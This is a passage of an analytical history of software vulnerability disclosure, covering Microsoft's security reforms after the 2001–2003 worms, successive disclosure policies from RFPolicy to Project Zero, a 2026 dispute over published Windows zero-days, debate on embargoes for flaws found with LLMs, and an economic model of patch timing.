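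In October 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's response center, turned the complaint into a general argument. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) admitted that the past year's worms needed flaws in software, and that Windows, Linux and Solaris all had them. But he argued that complex programs will always have flaws, so what matters is how people handle them. He defined information anarchy as publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard for how others may use them. All five worms he named exploited flaws for which such instructions were public, using the published techniques and in some cases the same file names and code.

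Culp then disputed the benefits that supporters of full disclosure claim. He argued that administrators don't need to know how a flaw works to protect themselves, any more than someone with a headache needs to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin. He also doubted that publication frightened administrators into patching, because some of the patches had been out for as much as a year when the worms struck. And he said vendors would become less open if openness kept leading to attacks. He wanted finders to work with the vendor and then publish which products were affected, what an attacker could do, and how to stop it, but not an exploit.

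The evidence largely supports Culp on patching. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 machines chosen at random from those infected on 19 July. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage and a predicted second attack, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. The share then jumped from 32 to 64 percent once the worm was spreading again. The owners of these machines had already failed to patch them for a month, so administrators in general were probably quicker. Nimda, a worm of September 2001, fits Culp's remark even better, because one of the flaws it used had been fixed eleven months earlier.

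Many of the owners would have ignored any advisory, however detailed. The number of infected machines rose each morning and fell each evening, which suggested to Moore and colleagues that many were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. They also found that Microsoft owned the networks with the most infected machines. A better patching campaign would have helped some of the desktop users, but leaving the web server off in the first place would have been more reliable.

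Culp is less convincing on whether published code caused the worms. He did not compare any worm with the code it supposedly came from, and for Code Red the resemblance was disputed. Asked in *Security woes* (Lemos, 2001) whether the number of worms would fall, Culp said that withholding exploits would make worms harder to create but was no panacea. He also denied that the campaign was about bad press and conceded that vendors, including Microsoft, had to write better software.

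### Schneier's reply

Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied in November that there really was a fire. He argued that the person who discloses a flaw did not create it, and that the flaw remains until somebody fixes it. He also pointed out that Culp's essay did not promise that Microsoft would promptly fix bugs reported to it privately.

His main argument was about incentives. A vendor can deny a flaw if the finder publishes only a vague warning, and can call it theoretical if the finder adds a scientific description, but it can do neither once the finder publishes working code. Microsoft's first response to pwdump in 1997 is a fair example of what he meant.

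But in the case of Code Red, Microsoft had accepted the report, written a patch and asked for one more week to get it right before eEye published anything. Its managers may well have acted because they remembered 1999 and expected eEye to publish sooner or later, but that is an argument for publishing details when a vendor stalls. Under Smith's proposal, eEye could still have threatened to publish everything if no patch came. Once a patch ships, the remaining reasons to publish details are to test the patch, build detectors and teach other researchers. After Code Red, the Bugtraq moderator Levy (2001) defended publication in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, arguing that it gives everyone a chance to close the holes. These benefits are real, but much smaller than the benefit of forcing a reluctant company to act.

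The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Schneier agreed that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He wanted people who found flaws to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix. The Register's *MS says stop discussing hack exploits* similarly opposed publishing exploit code but supported publishing details, which can help people protect themselves before a patch arrives. In eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* (2001), a director at the antivirus company Symantec backed Culp outright.

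The programmer Eric Raymond took the hardest line. Raymond (2001), in *If you can't stand the heat*, blamed Microsoft's "negligent engineering" and pointed out that the open-source Apache software ran two thirds of the world's web servers, yet attackers kept breaking into the much rarer IIS servers. The comparison reflected badly on IIS, but two of Culp's five worms, Ramen and Lion, had attacked Linux systems, and Raymond does not mention them when he praises the record of open-source software.

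### The Gates memo and the halt

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo called *Trustworthy computing*. He told them that when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". He praised the staff who sent out fixes around the clock, but said that the company had to cut the number of flaws that reached customers. Until then Microsoft had mostly changed how it responded to flaws, and Gates was now asking it to change how it designed software.

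Microsoft had begun some security programmes before the memo. In his November interview, Culp had pointed to the Secure Windows Initiative and to the Strategic Technology Protection Program, which Microsoft announced in October, a few weeks after Nimda. In December, the company had also begun a security review of its .NET programming tools. But the memo gave security engineers authority over product schedules for the first time.

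In February Microsoft stopped work on new features for the next server version of Windows. About 8,500 people took security training and then worked on the existing code. Teams listed the ways an attacker could reach each component, reviewed the code behind those entry points, and tested it with hostile input. They also asked whether each feature needed to be on by default. Managers had planned for about a month, but Gates told customers in July that the work had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

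Windows Server 2003, the product that came out of it, no longer installed IIS by default. If an administrator installed it, the web server started with most of its extensions off and handled requests with far fewer rights over the machine. These changes would have protected the unwitting owners in the Code Red figures even if every programmer had missed the unchecked buffer.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

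A one-off halt improves the security of only one product, so Microsoft turned the work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In 2004 it made the SDL mandatory for software that would handle personal data, run in businesses or connect to the internet. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who led much of the effort, described the process in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). The flaw behind Code Red helps illustrate what each stage is for.

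Engineers first take yearly security training, because few learned the subject at university. At the requirements stage, a central security team assigns an adviser to the product, and the product team agrees on what it must achieve before release. The adviser reports to the central team, not to the manager who wants to ship on time.

During design, the team builds a threat model that lists what is worth protecting, every point where outside data enters, and what an attacker might do there. The team also tries to reduce the attack surface, the amount of code that strangers can reach. A threat model for the IIS search component should have led the team to ask why anonymous visitors could reach an administrative function that few people used, and why the code ran with complete control of the machine. Limiting that access and those privileges would have made the bug far less useful to an attacker,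 even if it had remained in the code.

Programmers and testers should find the bug itself during the implementation stage. Programmers follow rules about which functions they may use, run tools that scan source code for common mistakes such as unchecked buffers, and review one another's work. Testers use fuzzing, feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashes. eEye had found the Code Red flaw in much the same way in a few hours, working outside Microsoft and without the source code.

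At the verification stage, once the features are complete, the whole team holds a shorter version of the 2002 halt and reviews old code as well as new. Some months before release, the central team conducts a final security review. It checks how the product team classified its bugs, runs further attacks, and examines whether the product is vulnerable to flaws recently reported in similar software. If the review finds serious problems, the product team has to fix them and ask at which earlier stage they should have been caught.

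When someone reports a flaw after release, the response center handles the report, and engineers look for the same mistake elsewhere and change the tools or the training to catch it. Outsiders' findings feed back into the process at two points, the final review and the response. This is firm evidence that reports of flaws shaped how Microsoft built software, but it doesn't show why the company was willing to pay for such a process.

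### Two more worms and a monthly patch day

The halt of 2002 did not protect the software that customers already had. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database. David Moore and other researchers later calculated that it had reached about 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A patch had been available for six months, but Microsoft had failed to install it on some of its own servers. After the patch came out, David Litchfield, the British researcher who had found the flaw, had shown working exploit code at a conference. The worm's author apparently used that code as a template, and Litchfield publicly questioned whether he should keep publishing exploits.

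Blaster, in August 2003, attacked ordinary Windows desktops as well as servers. A Polish group called Last Stage of Delirium had reported the flaw and withheld its exploit and the technical details, much as Culp had recommended. Within about ten days of the patch, other researchers had worked out the flaw and published attack code. Windows Server 2003 also contained the flaw, so the thousands of people who reviewed its code the year before had missed it.

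| Worm | Patch available | Worm appears | Days between | What the finder had released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 | 24 | Detailed explanation |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | Working code, after the patch |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | Neither code nor details |

Three worms are far too few to measure the effect of withholding details, but Blaster shows that once a patch is out, attackers can produce a worm even if the finder withholds the details. In all three cases customers had at least three weeks to install a fix. Microsoft had been releasing patches about once a week, and administrators complained that they could not keep up. On 9 October 2003 Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, announced that the company would release them once a month, except in emergencies. The first monthly batch came out on 15 October,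 and from November the batches came out on the second Tuesday of each month.

A fixed day helps because installing patches takes planning. A large company tests each patch against its own programs, schedules a time to restart its servers, and keeps staff on hand in case something breaks. If patches arrive at random, it has to repeat this work every week or neglect some of them. Releasing them together on a known date lets it book staff in advance and test once. Speed matters most just after release, when attackers start comparing the old and new files, as Maiffret had described.

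The drawback is that finished patches wait longer for release. If Microsoft completes a fix on a random day, it waits an average of three and a half days for a weekly release and about fifteen days for a monthly one, where the wait can reach nearly five weeks. Suppose the monthly schedule adds w days to the wait but leads customers to install patches s days sooner after release, and an unpatched machine faces a daily risk of d₀ before the release and d₁ after it. The monthly schedule reduces the total risk if d₁s is greater than d₀w. If the extra wait is twelve days and the daily risk is four times as high after release, customers would need to install patches more than three days sooner.

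When criminals are already using a flaw, d₀ is high, and waiting for the scheduled date does more harm than releasing the patch early. In late December 2005 attackers began to exploit a flaw in how Windows displayed certain image files, before any patch existed. Microsoft planned a fix for its regular date, 10 January, but released it on 5 January. The schedule also depends on finders, because publishing a flaw in the middle of the month either leaves customers exposed until the next batch or forces an emergency release.

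### Counting flaws before and after

Microsoft has published vulnerability counts to show that the new process worked. *Windows Vista One Year Vulnerability Report* (2008), by Jeff Jones, a director at the company, compares the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first year of Windows XP and of Vista. XP, which came out in October 2001, before the Gates memo, had 119. Vista, the first desktop Windows to go through the full SDL, had 66, or 45 percent fewer. Microsoft also counted 34 vulnerabilities in SQL Server 2000 over three years and 3 in SQL Server 2005, a fall of 91 percent.

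These figures count only the flaws that people found and disclosed. If a product has N flaws and each has a probability p of being found and disclosed within the year, the expected count is Np. Vista's 45 percent lower count therefore means 45 percent fewer flaws than XP only if p was the same for both. More people were hunting for Windows bugs in 2007 than in 2002, and if that raised p by 50 percent, Vista had about 63 percent fewer flaws than XP. But by 2007 some finders were selling flaws privately instead of disclosing them, which lowers p. If p had fallen by 45 percent, that alone would explain Vista's lower count, and the figures would show no benefit from the SDL.

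A fall in p is less likely to explain the SQL Server result, because p would have had to fall by nine tenths, though Slammer had drawn unusual attention to the older version. Both comparisons come from Microsoft. They count a trivial flaw the same as the one Blaster exploited, and they attribute the whole difference between two versions to the SDL, even though the company had rewritten some of the code for other reasons. They are decent evidence that the software improved, but they don't reliably show by how much.

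### Which pressure moved Microsoft?

The people who made the decisions gave several reasons for them. In his memo, Gates mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the widely reported viruses of that year, and said that new security problems were found every week in all kinds of software. He also had a commercial reason, because Microsoft was building .NET, a set of online services to which it hoped customers would entrust their data. He wrote that making .NET trustworthy now mattered more than any other part of the company's work. Lipner and Howard later listed market forces, the protection of critical infrastructure and the need for public trust. None of them described the change as a concession to researchers, though executives have an interest in sounding far-sighted.

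Pressure from government buyers probably came too late to have started it. John Gilligan, the chief information officer of the US Air Force, publicly warned that he would take his business to companies with better security, but not until March 2002, when the halt in Windows development was already under way. Before the memo, officials had mostly focused on other problems. In his testimony on Code Red, Rhodes listed five challenges for the government, including weak security at federal agencies and slow warnings, but did not include the quality of vendors' software.

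Pressure from customers came as Microsoft was preparing to launch .NET, when a reputation for unsafe servers threatened future sales as well as current ones. The research firm Gartner told companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look at once for alternatives to IIS. Microsoft noticed, and Schneier quotes Michael Lane Thomas, who promoted .NET for the company, as saying that abandoning IIS "would only accomplish what the industrial terrorists want". There is no public record of cancelled orders, or of managers discussing them, so nobody can tell whether Microsoft was losing business or only feared that it would.

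Published flaws also influenced Microsoft independently of the worms. On 20 December 2001 the company patched a severe hole in Windows XP, two months after launching it as the most secure Windows yet. eEye had found this flaw too. No major worm had used it, but it embarrassed Microsoft less than four weeks before Gates sent his memo. Outsiders had also spent years showing that Microsoft's code was full of such holes, and without their reports its engineers would have known less about where to look.

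The damage done by worms, and the customer anger that followed, best explain the size and timing of Microsoft's security programmes. People had been publishing software flaws since the mid-1990s, but by 2000 this had led Microsoft to set up only a response team of five or six people and a code review that began with two or three. Within five months of Nimda, 8,500 people at Microsoft had stopped building new features and were working on security instead. Microsoft introduced its monthly patch day two months after Blaster, and turned its next big update for Windows XP into a security release that switched on the firewall by default.

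Publication still played a part, because Slammer's author seems to have borrowed a researcher's code and Code Red's may have drawn on what eEye and HighSpeed Junkie released. To that extent, publishers pushed Microsoft to act by making it easier for criminals to hurt its customers, and few of them would want to call that a success. Microsoft also acted quickly on Blaster and the image flaw of 2005, which suggests that it would have responded to serious attacks even without publication. The finders of the Blaster flaw had kept their details to themselves, and criminals were using the image flaw before there was a patch to study.

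## How disclosure rules and deadlines were negotiated, 2000 to 2026

When eEye gave Microsoft a week in 1999, it had no rule to cite, and vendors could fairly complain that every finder counted the days differently. On 12 June 2000 the hacker Rain forest puppy (2000) put his own terms in writing in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*. He told Bugtraq readers that vendors kept protesting that they had never had a chance to respond, or appealing to some unwritten standard of notice. He said he would follow the policy in all his future disclosures, and others could use it or ignore it.

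He was not the first to write such terms. Duo's timeline lists a 1999 policy from the Nomad Mobile Research Center, a hacker group. That policy promised vendors a month's notice of the most serious flaws and otherwise a week to respond. But RFPolicy was free to copy and came with a paragraph finders could paste into their first e-mail.

### Five working days, or forty-five

The first version of RFPolicy gave the vendor two days to reply and then five more before publication. Readers sent in more than 400 suggestions, and by October rain forest puppy (2000) had changed the terms in *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*. The vendor now had five working days, by the finder's calendar, to make contact, and an automatic reply did not count. After that it had to report progress at least every five working days. The policy set no deadline for the fix, and a vendor that stayed in contact should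 get whatever time it needed, within reason.

Under these terms, the finder alone decides when to publish. He should publish after five days if the vendor never answers, and he may also publish if the vendor answers but later stops responding. He should help the vendor reproduce the problem, and he shouldn't ask for money, because that could look like extortion. Once the vendor announces the flaw or ships a patch, the finder may publish everything. Rain forest puppy thought vague warnings were pointless, since other researchers would go looking for the flaw and might not follow any rules.

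RFPolicy dealt with the most common complaint on Bugtraq, that vendors ignored their mail, and it required very little of an honest vendor. It did less to prevent delays. Sun could have kept RepSec waiting in 1998 without breaking these rules, as long as it sent a message every week.

Until October 2000, CERT/CC had always held reports back until the vendor had a fix. That month it promised to publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier if attacks had begun, or later if the repair meant changing an internet standard, and it would negotiate the date with vendors. The policy did not require vendors to acknowledge a report by a set date, but they gained nothing by staying silent. CERT/CC made the final decision, and neither the finder nor the vendor could veto it. It would not publish exploits. It thought 45 days was already difficult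 for a large company to meet, and did not expect a shorter deadline to produce fixes any sooner.

This was a large concession to the full-disclosure camp. CERT/CC had no product to sell and no quarrel with vendors, and its secrecy had driven people to Bugtraq. It now accepted that vendors needed a deadline, though a vendor with a good reason could still negotiate more time.

### The "information cartel"

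On 8 November 2001, a few weeks after Scott Culp's essay against "information anarchy", Microsoft announced an alliance with five security companies: BindView, Foundstone, Guardent, @stake and Internet Security Systems. The alliance's chief architect was Chris Wysopal of @stake. Wysopal had been a member of the L0pht under the name Weld Pond, and rain forest puppy had thanked him for ideas used in the first RFPolicy.

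Poulsen (2001) reports in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* that members of the alliance who found a flaw would leave demonstration code and details of how to exploit it out of their first public advisory. They could publish a fuller notice 30 days later. The 30 days ran from the first advisory, so they gave customers time to install a patch but put no pressure on a vendor to write one. The alliance left deadlines for vendors to an international standard it planned to draft. Wysopal wanted that standard to be as strict with vendors as with researchers.

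During the 30 days, members could share the details with the police, with bodies that protect critical infrastructure, and with anyone bound by an enforceable promise of secrecy, which could include paying clients and the other members. Elias Levy, who had recently stopped moderating Bugtraq, told Poulsen that "what's being created here is an information cartel". He argued that security companies would look better to their customers if the public knew less than the companies did. Marc Maiffret of eEye expected the alliance to call everyone else irresponsible and drive some researchers underground. Christopher Klaus of Internet Security Systems replied that nobody was forming "a secret society of exploits".

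Levy also had an interest, as chief technologist of SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq, sold alerts about new flaws and published Poulsen's article. But he was right about who would get the details. Microsoft later set up a similar programme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which tells makers of security software about flaws early so that they can prepare defences. Duo records that in 2012 attack code for a serious Windows flaw leaked from the programme onto a Chinese-language forum. The leak shows that details can escape from a group even when every member has promised to keep them secret, but a single leak is weak evidence against sharing, since the programme also protected many customers sooner.

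### A standard that nobody adopted

In February 2002 Wysopal and Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, submitted a draft called *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, the vendor would acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. If the vendor could not meet that deadline, it would explain why, and the finder would allow more time as long as the vendor was acting in good faith. A finder who got no answer would bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC before publishing. After the patch came out, the finder would hold back the details for up to 30 days.

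The draft was a reasonable attempt to combine the earlier rules: RFPolicy's duty to reply, a target date like CERT/CC's, and the alliance's pause after the patch. But members of the Task Force objected that they wrote technical protocols and should not regulate how people behave, and the two men withdrew it in March. Microsoft and its partners then formed the Organization for Internet Safety, whose 2003 guidelines kept the seven days and treated 30 days as a starting point for the fix. The guidelines were voluntary, and finders who disliked them now had somewhere else to publish.

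Len Rose created the Full-Disclosure mailing list on 9 July 2002, and John Cartwright ran it. Its founders disliked the control that moderators had over Bugtraq, and the new list published posts without checking them first. About a week after it opened, Symantec agreed to buy SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq. The deal would put Bugtraq under a security vendor's control, which seemed to confirm the founders' fears.

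The list carried a lot of abuse and rubbish, but it made every finder's threat to publish more credible because no moderator could be persuaded to hold back a post. When Cartwright closed it in March 2014, he blamed a demand to remove many old messages, which had come from a member of the security community rather than a vendor. Gordon Lyon, who maintained a large archive of security lists, restarted it within days.

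### Tavis Ormandy's five days

On Saturday 5 June 2010, Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the help program of Windows XP. A malicious web page could use a special kind of link to open the program and make it run commands. Five days later, he published the details and a working exploit on Full-Disclosure.

Critics accused Ormandy of giving Microsoft only five days. He answered that he had spent those days trying to get the company to promise a fix within 60 days. Microsoft said it had needed until the end of the week to work out a schedule. Ormandy also wrote that Microsoft would have ignored him if he had not sent an exploit. Schneier had made the same argument in 2001, but by 2010 Microsoft had a large response team and a much better record.

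Criminals were using the flaw within a week, and by the end of June Microsoft had counted attacks on more than 10,000 computers. It released a patch on 13 July, 38 days after the report. That was three weeks sooner than Ormandy had asked for, probably partly because he had published the flaw. But he could have publicly set a 60-day deadline and waited to see whether Microsoft met it. Many of those computers' owners would then have had the patch before the exploit was public.

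On 20 July, members of Google's security team, including Ormandy, published their own proposal. They objected that "responsible disclosure" allowed vendors to leave a flaw unfixed for years and still call the finder irresponsible for disclosing it. They suggested an upper limit of 60 days for fixing critical flaws in widely used software.

Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" two days later. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris, who worked with outside researchers for the company, explained that the word was too subjective. She credited the new name to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation, who had suggested it after a panel at the RSA security conference. She also quoted Wysopal, who had used "responsible" in the title of his own draft and now found the word "too loaded". Her post does not mention Ormandy. Kouns probably suggested the name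 before Ormandy's disclosure, so the disclosure may have sped up the change without causing it.

The new policy differed from the old one mainly in what happened during an attack. Under responsible disclosure, as Moussouris defined it, the finder told only the vendor until the patch came out. Under the new policy, if criminals were already using the flaw, finder and vendor could publish a warning together before the patch was ready. If a vendor would not or could not respond, the finder could try an advisory with limited details and no exploit before resorting to full disclosure. Microsoft still refused to name a deadline and wanted finder and vendor to agree on a date. Moussouris asked finders to be flexible, because an update that failed on even one percent of machines could affect millions of customers. This was a real danger that finders tended to overlook. But a vendor could still delay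 as long as it wanted by rejecting every proposed date, unless the finder was willing to risk a conflict with it.

### Project Zero's ninety days

In July 2014, Google started Project Zero, a research team that looks for flaws in any widely used software, including Google's own. The team gives every vendor 90 days from the report and then publishes the details, whether or not a patch exists. In January 2015, it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's regular patch date, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained publicly in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015).

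Neither company gave way in public, but a month later Project Zero changed its rule. A vendor with a patch scheduled for shortly after the deadline could now have up to 14 extra days, which would have covered the disputed flaw. Deadlines also no longer fell on weekends or holidays. These allowances were small, and Project Zero still refused extensions to vendors without a finished patch, which was the part of the rule that mattered to it.

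The team has since adjusted what it publishes and when:

- Since 2021, if the vendor ships a patch within the 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before it publishes the details, so that customers have time to install it. If there is no patch, the details come out on day 90.
- When criminals are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90, with a possible extension of three.
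- In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week. The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw itself.

The early notice is meant for companies that build their products from other people's software. A phone maker, for instance, may use a chip company's driver and not learn that the driver needs fixing until long after the chip company has written a patch. The notice also makes the deadline public from the first week, so a vendor's customers can ask about it before it passes.

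Vendors nearly always meet Project Zero's deadline, according to the team's own figures. Between February 2015 and July 2019 the team counted 1,434 resolved reports. Vendors fixed 1,224 of the reported flaws within 90 days and another 174 within the 14 extra days. The remaining 36, or 2.5 percent, became public without a patch. In 2021 vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw, down from about 80 three years earlier, and missed the extended deadline only once.

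These figures are good evidence that large vendors can work to a fixed deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made vendors faster, because Project Zero has never given a comparable group unlimited time, and vendors also got better at patching for other reasons. Still, the 174 fixes in the extra fortnight suggest that many engineers were working towards the deadline. A vendor that knows Project Zero will publish on the day has little reason to press for more time. Ormandy's 2010 deadline, by contrast, was a proposal that Microsoft had not accepted.

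| Rule | Time to acknowledge | Time to fix | Who decides on publication | If the vendor is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0 (2000) | 5 working days, then updates every 5 | No limit while the vendor keeps in touch | The finder | The finder publishes |
| CERT/CC (2000) | None set | 45 days, negotiable | CERT/CC | CERT/CC publishes after 45 days |
| Microsoft's alliance (2001) | Left to a later standard | Left to a later standard | The member, who withholds details for 30 days after the first advisory | Left to a later standard |
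| Christey and Wysopal's draft (2002) | 7 days | 30 days, with extensions | Finder and vendor together | The finder brings in a coordinator, then may publish |
| Microsoft's coordinated disclosure (2010) | None set | By agreement | Finder and vendor together | A limited warning first, full details as a last resort |
| Project Zero (since 2021) | None set | 90 days, or 7 during attacks | Project Zero | Project Zero publishes at the deadline |

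### Six Windows exploits and a grudge

Between 3 April and 17 May 2026, someone calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published working exploits for six Windows zero-days, flaws that become public before the vendor has a patch. He gave Microsoft no deadline. The first, BlueHammer, let a user with limited rights reach the database of password hashes and take over the machine. Pwdump had copied the same database in 1997, but it needed administrator rights. Clubic's *Microsoft tente-t-il de faire taire un chercheur ?* explains that another of the six, YellowKey, got round Windows' disk encryption with a prepared USB stick and a restart.

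He described the releases as a protest. He claimed that Microsoft's response center had ignored his reports, refused to pay him and threatened to destroy his life, according to *Восемь 0-day против Microsoft* (2026) in the Russian security magazine Xakep. In a blog post quoted in The Hacker News (2026), he wrote that he had asked Microsoft to talk to him and "you refused, humiliated me". He also wrote that Microsoft had deleted the account he used to report bugs. Microsoft told CPO Magazine that it does not remove accounts from its reporting portal and that it could not tell which account he meant.

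GitHub, which Microsoft owns, banned him on 23 May, and GitLab, an independent rival, did the same three days later. On 27 May Microsoft wrote in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that he had not shared the details before release, and that putting exploits for unpatched flaws into criminals' hands was "never justifiable". It added that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity". Microsoft did not say whether that included him, but many readers assumed it did. Microsoft also complained that the six flaws "were not responsibly disclosed", a phrase it had officially given up in 2010.

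Moussouris, who had since left Microsoft, was among the first to object. HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher* quotes her calling the threat "over the top" and predicting that researchers would stop trusting the company. Kevin Beaumont, another former employee, called the affair a "dumpster fire" of Microsoft's own making, though he did not support the releases. Cisco had gone further in 2005, when it took legal action against the researcher Mike Lynn over a conference talk. Microsoft backed down within a week. *Nightmare-Eclipse*, a page of reports on the case by the Taiwanese site iThome, records that by 3 June the company was assuring researchers that it would not sue them for publishing their work.

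In September the man behind the name Nightmare Eclipse identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, who had worked for the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team he was attacking. Xakep's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave him notice in March 2025, a few months before he expected permanent residence in Germany. He challenged the dismissal in a Cologne labour court, turned down a financial settlement because he wanted to stay in the country, and lost. Most of these details come from Naceri himself. He also admitted lying when he claimed that Microsoft was suing him, so his story about the deleted account needs evidence beyond his word.

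His releases did lead Microsoft to issue patches. It fixed BlueHammer in its April batch, eleven days after he published it, and YellowKey and another of the six flaws in June. By November, when he released an exploit called SignDrop, the company had patched almost all of his earlier ones, according to Punto Informatico's *SignDrop*. But his releases also put customers at risk. The security firm Huntress found intruders using BlueHammer on 10 April, before the patch, and two more of his exploits on 16 April. He also began releasing new exploits just after Microsoft's monthly patch day, when the next batch was a month away.

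One of the six exploits, MiniPlasma, also makes Project Zero's figures slightly less reliable. It used a flaw that Project Zero had identified in 2020, and Barracuda Networks concluded, in an analysis cited by Clubic, that the fix had never reached Windows 11. If that is right, a vendor can be recorded as meeting a deadline while its customers remain exposed for years, and nobody will find out unless someone re-examines the old flaw.

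A disclosure deadline works as a bargain because the vendor can avoid publication by fixing the flaw. Naceri offered Microsoft no such bargain. His complaint was about his job and his right to live in Germany, which no patch could settle. In September he also published exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). The clearest change in Microsoft's conduct, its promise not to sue, followed protests by researchers who mostly coordinate with vendors.

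### When someone else finds the same flaw

An embargo protects customers only while nobody else finds the flaw, and people have long made the same discoveries independently. In 2009 a group of companies was privately fixing a flaw in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, when Martin Rex, an engineer at SAP, found it himself and posted it to a public mailing list. A working attack on Twitter appeared within days.

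AI tools may have made this much more common. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted on 28 April 2026, Stanley (2026) asked subscribers to oss-security, a public mailing list on open-source security, whether embargoes still made sense. His projects were getting a flood of reports from people who searched code with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. He was tempted to assume that anyone else with such a tool could easily find the same flaws. He also worried that companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret patch might leak it to later users. He did not know how long that would take or how often it happens.

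The next day Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a large Linux company, reported that several independent groups using LLMs had sent his team the same flaws while these were still under embargo. In May Alan Coopersmith added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree with Stanley. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with LLMs and fix them quickly in the open, because secrecy slows repairs by limiting how many people can work on them and has no benefit if a criminal has run the same tool.

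A correspondent from a company called ROI AI disagreed, arguing that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure. The correspondent added that duplicates seemed rare, since nobody had called any of the company's dozen or so reports to one project a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that maintainers had probably stopped answering such mail, and suspected that a machine was writing ROI AI's messages. But ROI AI accepted that maintainers could work on a fix in public as long as they left out the sensitive details, so the dispute was mainly about publishing the report itself.

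Lang's observation is first-hand, but he gave no count, and the answer depends on one. Suppose other people find a given flaw at an average rate of λ a day and a share q of them are criminals. The chance that at least one criminal finds it during an embargo of T days is then 1 − e^(−qλT). If one other person finds the flaw each month and one finder in twenty is a criminal, that chance is about 14 percent over 90 days and about 1 percent over a week. If half the finders are criminals, the figures rise to about 78 and 11 percent. Publishing the report at once reveals the flaw to every criminal who reads the list. On these numbers, frequent rediscovery is a good reason to shorten embargoes to days but a weaker reason to abolish them, unless working in secret makes the repair far slower.

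A threat to publish on a fixed date still works against a large vendor that is slow or dismissive, if the finder is known to keep to such dates. Project Zero's record is the best evidence for this, though the figures up to 2021 predate the flood of AI-assisted reports. As rediscovery becomes more common, the finder's silence protects the vendor less, and the vendor has to hurry anyway because the next person to find the flaw may give no notice. The threat was never much use against the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, because they already know about more flaws than they have time to fix and a deadline doesn't give them more help.

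## What patching records show about the effect of disclosure

CERT/CC chose its 45-day deadline by judgement. Arora, Telang and Xu, three researchers at the same university, built a mathematical model to find the deadline that would do the least harm. They circulated it in 2004 as *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* and published a journal version in 2008. Two of them also helped collect records of real patches, which economists still use to estimate how much disclosure speeds up patching.

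### Why vendors patch too late

In the model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC picks the day T when it will publish a flaw. The vendor knows T and picks the day τ when it will release a patch. C(τ) is what the vendor spends to have the patch ready by day τ. It falls as τ gets later, because a rushed patch takes engineers away from other work. L(τ, T) is what customers lose to attacks before the patch arrives. It grows with every day of delay, and faster once the flaw is public.

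The vendor bears only a share, λ, of its customers' losses. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, describe λ as the part that reaches the vendor through lost sales, a damaged reputation or, if the law changed, liability. λ depends on how willing customers are to punish the vendor and how much competition the vendor faces. So the vendor picks the τ that minimizes C(τ) + λL(τ, T), while the best τ for society minimizes C(τ) + L(τ, T).

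Each day a vendor delays a patch saves it some money but costs its customers something in attacks. The vendor releases the patch when the daily saving falls to λ times the customers' daily loss. The best time for society to get the patch is when the saving falls to the full loss. If λ is less than 1, the vendor therefore patches too late, even if its managers are honest and competent.

An example with invented numbers shows what a deadline can do about this. Suppose a few criminals have found a secret flaw, and their attacks cost customers $1,000 a day. Once the flaw is public, attacks cost customers $9,000 a day. A patch ready on day τ costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by τ, so a patch on day 60 costs $60,000 and one on day 120 costs $30,000. The vendor bears a quarter of customers' losses, and attacks stop when the patch comes out.

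| Coordinator publishes | Vendor patches | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 40 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| Day 0 | Day 40 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |

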